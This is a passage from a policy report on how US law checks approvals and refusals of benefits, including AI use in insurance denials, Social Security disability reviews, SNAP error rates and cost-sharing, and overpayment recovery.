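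States differ in what insurers must disclose and to whom. Washington requires insurers to tell the patient and the doctor the qualifications of the clinician responsible for a refusal. Iowa requires a similar statement, but only to the doctor who made the request. Georgia does not explicitly require insurers to disclose their use of AI to members or providers. Knowing a reviewer's credentials is of limited use, because Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors. Patients would learn more from a list of the records the reviewer had read.

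### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to include a ten-year ban on such regulation in the 2025 budget law. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that told the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that such an order can't override state law by itself, but it worries that the threat of a lawsuit will lead states to pass weaker protections or enforce them less.

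The administration has since recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws. According to KFF, the proposal would also preserve general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. In May 2026, KFF described the fate of state protections in health insurance as an open question. Limits on automated refusals could fit either category, since an insurer would call them a burden on AI and a state would call them ordinary consumer protection.

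A federal lawsuit has helped delay enforcement of Colorado's general AI law, but the law firm Snell & Wilmer reported in June that it did not affect the state's insurance law, HB26-1139. States could further reduce the risk of a legal challenge by regulating the refusal instead of the technology. A law that requires a clinician to read the patient's records before refusing care, whatever tools the insurer uses, would be harder to attack as an AI law and would also apply to simple software such as PxDx.

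## US Social Security and food assistance: checking approvals more than denials

Most of the laws in the previous section protect people from wrongful refusals. Social Security disability benefits and SNAP, the US food assistance programme, have stronger checks on approvals than on denials. In both programmes, states decide who qualifies but the federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, so a state that approved too many people bore little of the cost. Congress has therefore focused on preventing states from granting benefits they shouldn't.

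### A second look at half of disability approvals

Suppose Dora Pell's father can't work after his stroke and applies for disability insurance. A state agency collects his medical records and decides whether he is disabled. If it approves his claim, the file has a roughly even chance of being reviewed before Social Security pays him. If it denies the claim, the law doesn't require anyone to review the decision unless he appeals.

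Section 221(c) of the Social Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, requires the agency to review at least 50 percent of the disability insurance applications that states approve, before anyone acts on the approval. Where feasible, the agency must choose the approvals most likely to be wrong. It may also review denials, but the law sets no minimum for them. According to legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, the required share of approvals was 15 percent in 1981, 35 percent in 1982 and 65 percent after that, until Congress changed the rule in 1990. A 2005 law extended the reviews to adults who apply for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports disabled people with little money.

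The agency has good reason to check approvals because someone who is wrongly approved has no incentive to complain, so it will find the mistake only if it looks. People who are wrongly refused can appeal, though the argument for focusing on approvals is weaker when few of them do.

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024 has the newest figures found. The agency reviewed about 358,000 decisions, nearly all of them new approvals, and sent 14,700 back to the states to correct. It expected about 5,700 of those, or 1.6 percent of all the decisions it reviewed, to become refusals or terminations. The rate is probably lower among the approvals it didn't review, because it tries to review the ones most likely to be wrong.

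The reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, and the agency expects them to save $919 million over the recipients' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. In 2011 the return was about $16, according to the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats. The reviews save so much because disability benefits can last for decades and bring Medicare coverage with them. Each review costs about $200 and each refusal that survives appeal saves about $290,000, so the reviews would pay for themselves if only one in 1,400 led to a lasting refusal. For SSI alone, the return is about $3 per dollar because the savings per case are much smaller. An agency that approves claims automatically could use the same reasoning to decide which approvals to check first.

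However, the agency expects only about 3,200 of the 5,700 reversals to survive appeal. It expects the other 2,500 or so people, about 45 percent of those who lose their approval in these reviews, to get it back eventually. That doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong, since some of these people will become more ill or find new evidence. But the estimate of $12 per dollar covers only the government's money and leaves out what these people lose while they wait.

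### The Bellmon reviews

Applicants who are denied by a state can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for Social Security but is supposed to decide independently. In the late 1970s, members of Congress worried that these judges were approving too many people and that an applicant's chances depended on which judge heard the case. In 1980, Congress passed an amendment sponsored by Senator Henry Bellmon of Oklahoma that required the agency to review judges' decisions on its own initiative.

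The agency concentrated on lenient judges, although the amendment did not require it to. From October 1981, it reviewed approvals by judges who approved at least 70 percent of their cases. It later selected judges for review by how often its Appeals Council, the body above them, found fault with their decisions.

A high approval rate doesn't show that a judge is making mistakes. The hearing was usually the first time an applicant had met anyone who would decide the claim, and the meeting could affect the decision. In a test for the Bellmon programme, researchers took a sample of files, removed everything about the applicant's appearance at the hearing, and gave the files to other judges. The original judges had approved more than 60 percent of these applicants, but the new ones approved 46 percent. The test can't show whether the new judges avoided being swayed by sympathy or missed real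 evidence of disability.

The judges' professional association sued. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal district court in Washington found that the agency had been so preoccupied with approval rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to approve fewer people. The court saw no evidence that any judge had consciously given in, but it thought the pressure might have affected some close cases, especially those that depended on subjective evidence. It concluded that the agency had violated the spirit of the law that protects judges' independence, but it ordered no changes because the agency had already moved away from targeting approval rates.

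The ruling is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't measure how many decisions changed. Reviewing only approvals lowers the approval rate even if no judge reacts to it. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases, approve 600 and refuse 400, and get 10 percent of each group wrong. They have approved 60 people who don't qualify and refused 40 who do. A perfect review of only the approvals would remove the 60 and leave 540 people with benefits, but it wouldn't correct the 40 wrongful refusals. A perfect review of every case would also approve those 40, so all 580 eligible applicants would have benefits.

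Judges who do react will lower the rate further. A judge who is unsure about a claim has a reason to refuse it if only approvals bring scrutiny. The Social Security Administration notes that its savings estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as state examiners becoming more thorough and accurate because of feedback from the reviews. Feedback only on approvals could also make today's examiners stricter.

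If staff have to write detailed reasons for every refusal but can approve a claim with one click, some will approve doubtful claims to save time. Many supporters of one-sided automation would accept that, but the agency should expect *g*, the share of ineligible people in the queue whom reviewers approve, to rise.

### Two error rates for food assistance

SNAP has one error rate for payments and another for refusals. Each month, states review a sample of households that receive benefits, and federal officials use the results to set the official payment error rate. If Dora receives SNAP and works more hours than the state expected, she may still qualify, but for $90 a month less. The $90 overpayment counts as an error. The rate adds underpayments to overpayments.

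The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which oversees the programme, put the national payment error rate at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, in the 2025 fiscal year. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) divides this into overpayments of 9.28 percent and underpayments of 1.33 percent. Most overpayments went to households that qualified for some benefit but received the wrong amount. The rate is therefore a poor measure of fraud. It also misses common kinds, such as thieves copying benefit cards, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

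The second rate covers households whose benefits a state refused, terminated or suspended. The official rate for 2024 was 43.81 percent, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). It appears to have fallen to about 38 percent in 2025, according to provisional figures in the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary*. The states reported those figures themselves, so the official rate may differ.

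Like the 2022 figure cited earlier, these rates combine wrong decisions with other faults, such as a skipped step, a late decision or an unclear notice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an overall rate of 44.5 percent for 2023, with an inaccurate decision in 17 percent of cases. The 17 percent is the closest figure to a rate of wrongful denials, although it may include people the state refused for the wrong reason but who were ineligible on other grounds.

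The other faults can still cost an eligible person their benefits. In 2023, 17 percent of states' requests for proof and 17 percent of their notices about missed interviews were faulty. An applicant who isn't told which payslip the state wants may not send it, and the resulting denial can look correct in the file. The overall rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to 45 percent in 2023. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024), reviewers have counted late actions and faulty notices since the 2012 fiscal year, so a broader definition doesn't explain the rise.

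### Making states pay for payment errors

Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the 2025 budget law, most states will pay a share from October 2027, based on their payment error rate. A state with a rate below 6 percent will pay nothing. A state will pay 5 percent of benefits if its rate is at least 6 but below 8 percent, 10 percent if it is at least 8 but below 10 percent, and 15 percent if it is 10 percent or more. In the first year, states can use their rate for either 2025 or 2026. States with rates of at least 13.33 percent will start paying one or two years later.

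The rate for refusals has no effect on what a state pays. This table compares five states, using payment error rates and expected shares from Bergh and Rosenbaum and the federal figures on refusals:

| State | Payment error rate, 2025 | Share of benefits the state would pay in the first year | Faulty refusals, terminations and suspensions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.5% | None | 7% |
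| Utah | 5.5% | None | 67% |
| Texas | 9.3% | 10% | 66% |
| Massachusetts | 12.5% | 15% | 21% |
| Georgia | 15.2% | None (delayed) | 82% |

Massachusetts would owe about $350 million and Utah would owe nothing, although Utah's refusals were faulty three times as often as Massachusetts's. Utah isn't typical of states with accurate payments, though. Of the nine states with payment error rates below 6 percent, seven also had a lower rate of faulty refusals than the national average. A well-run office can evidently do well on both measures, so a low payment error rate doesn't by itself suggest that a state is turning eligible people away.

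Supporters of the law think a state should bear some of the cost when it misspends federal money. The House Agriculture Committee argued in *Holding States Accountable* that the target was realistic because every state had achieved an error rate below 6 percent at some point in the previous ten years. This is a fair argument for making states pay something, but the law's thresholds make the amounts erratic. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) find in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone. The delay for states with the highest error rates is also hard to defend. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year and may now owe about $100 million. It would have avoided that bill in the first year if its rate had stayed above 13.33 percent.

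The thresholds can also reward a state for removing eligible people. Suppose a state pays out $1 billion in benefits, of which $101 million is wrong. Its error rate is 10.1 percent, and it owes $150 million. It then demands so many documents from people with irregular wages that it cuts off households receiving $10 million, of which $3 million was paid in error. The error rate falls to 9.9 percent, and the state owes $99 million. That is $51 million less than before, although $7 million of the benefits it ended were being paid correctly.

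The state could get almost the same result by enrolling more people whose benefits are easy to calculate. If it paid an extra $15 million without any mistakes, its error rate would fall to 9.95 percent and it would owe $101.5 million. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, also notes that states still have an incentive to enrol some households under the new law. So the law still favours automatic approval for people such as pensioners with a fixed income, if software can work out their benefits more accurately than staff do. For people whose hours change every week, it gives states a reason to ask for more proof or to check more often. These people already fared worst in the worked example, where software approved fewer claimants with irregular work.

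Some states appear to be responding this way. SNAP caseloads fell by 10 percent between June 2025 and April 2026 even though unemployment rose slightly, according to Corinth. The cost-sharing rule can't account for the whole fall, because the same law tightened work requirements and removed many legal immigrants from the programme. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the rule, report that the number of recipients in Arizona fell by more than half in ten months. The state had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded much more paperwork. Some applicants said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived with them. Arizona has since dropped the general demand for proof of who lives in a household. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew twice as often.

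It is too early to tell whether the law has made payments more accurate. APHSA (2026), an association of state agencies, notes that the 2025 error rates mostly reflect work done before the law passed. Congress could reduce the incentive to refuse eligible people by counting the benefits they should have received as underpayments. A state that wrongly refused someone $200 a month would then add $200 to its errors, just as it does when it overpays someone by $200.

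### A public employee for every decision

Federal law also restricts who may decide a SNAP claim. States must use merit staff, public employees hired under civil-service rules, to certify that a household is eligible. The requirement covers both approvals and refusals. Ho and colleagues trace such rules to the New Deal of the 1930s, when they were meant to keep benefit decisions fair and free of politics. They also describe federal rules that direct states to have merit staff make decisions but to buy their technology from outside companies. This leaves states unsure how much of a decision they may hand to software.

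Software can look up an applicant's wages and calculate a benefit, but a state that let it approve claims with nobody involved would risk breaking the staffing rule. This is true even for a pensioner whose only income is a Social Security payment that the state can confirm in seconds. An official could approve such a claim after a quick glance. A cursory review like this does much less harm when the software recommends an approval than when it recommends a refusal.

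The staffing rule has not prevented a high rate of faulty refusals. Staff may have been too busy to handle claims properly. The 2025 law could make that worse, because it cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent starting in October 2026. If states then hire fewer staff, requiring an employee for every easy approval will leave less time for difficult claims.

### When a wrongful grant becomes a debt

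In SNAP, states usually recover overpayments by reducing the household's monthly benefit. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the money overpaid in 2023. Households typically have to repay these overpayments too.

Social Security has changed how much of a monthly benefit it withholds to recover an overpayment several times. Until early 2024, it normally withheld a retired or disabled worker's whole benefit until it had recovered the overpayment. In March 2024 it lowered the default to 10 percent. In March 2025 it announced a return to 100 percent, but in April it set the default at 50 percent for new overpayments. For SSI, the default stayed at 10 percent. Recipients can appeal, ask for a lower rate, or apply for the exception for people who were not at fault.

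Suppose Dora's father receives $1,500 a month in disability insurance, and the agency decides it should not have paid him for six months. He owes $9,000. If the agency withholds 50 percent of his benefit, he receives $750 a month for a year. At 10 percent, he loses $150 a month for five years, and at 100 percent, he receives no benefit for six months. If he no longer qualifies for benefits, the agency has nothing to withhold and asks him for the money directly.

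For applicants, the best argument for Social Security's reviews is that they check approvals before payment. An applicant whose claim was approved by mistake still loses the benefit, but he doesn't end up in debt. An agency that approves claims automatically and audits them later can pay people quickly, but it risks leaving them in debt and making them bear much of the cost of correcting mistakes.

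The worked example counted the loss from a wrongful grant as a third of the loss from a wrongful denial, but the loss from a wrongful grant therefore depends partly on whether the agency recovers overpayments. If the agency recovers every dollar, a mistake may cost it little and the recipient a great deal. If it writes off overpayments to people who answered its questions truthfully, it bears the loss itself and has a stronger reason to test the software before letting it approve claims.
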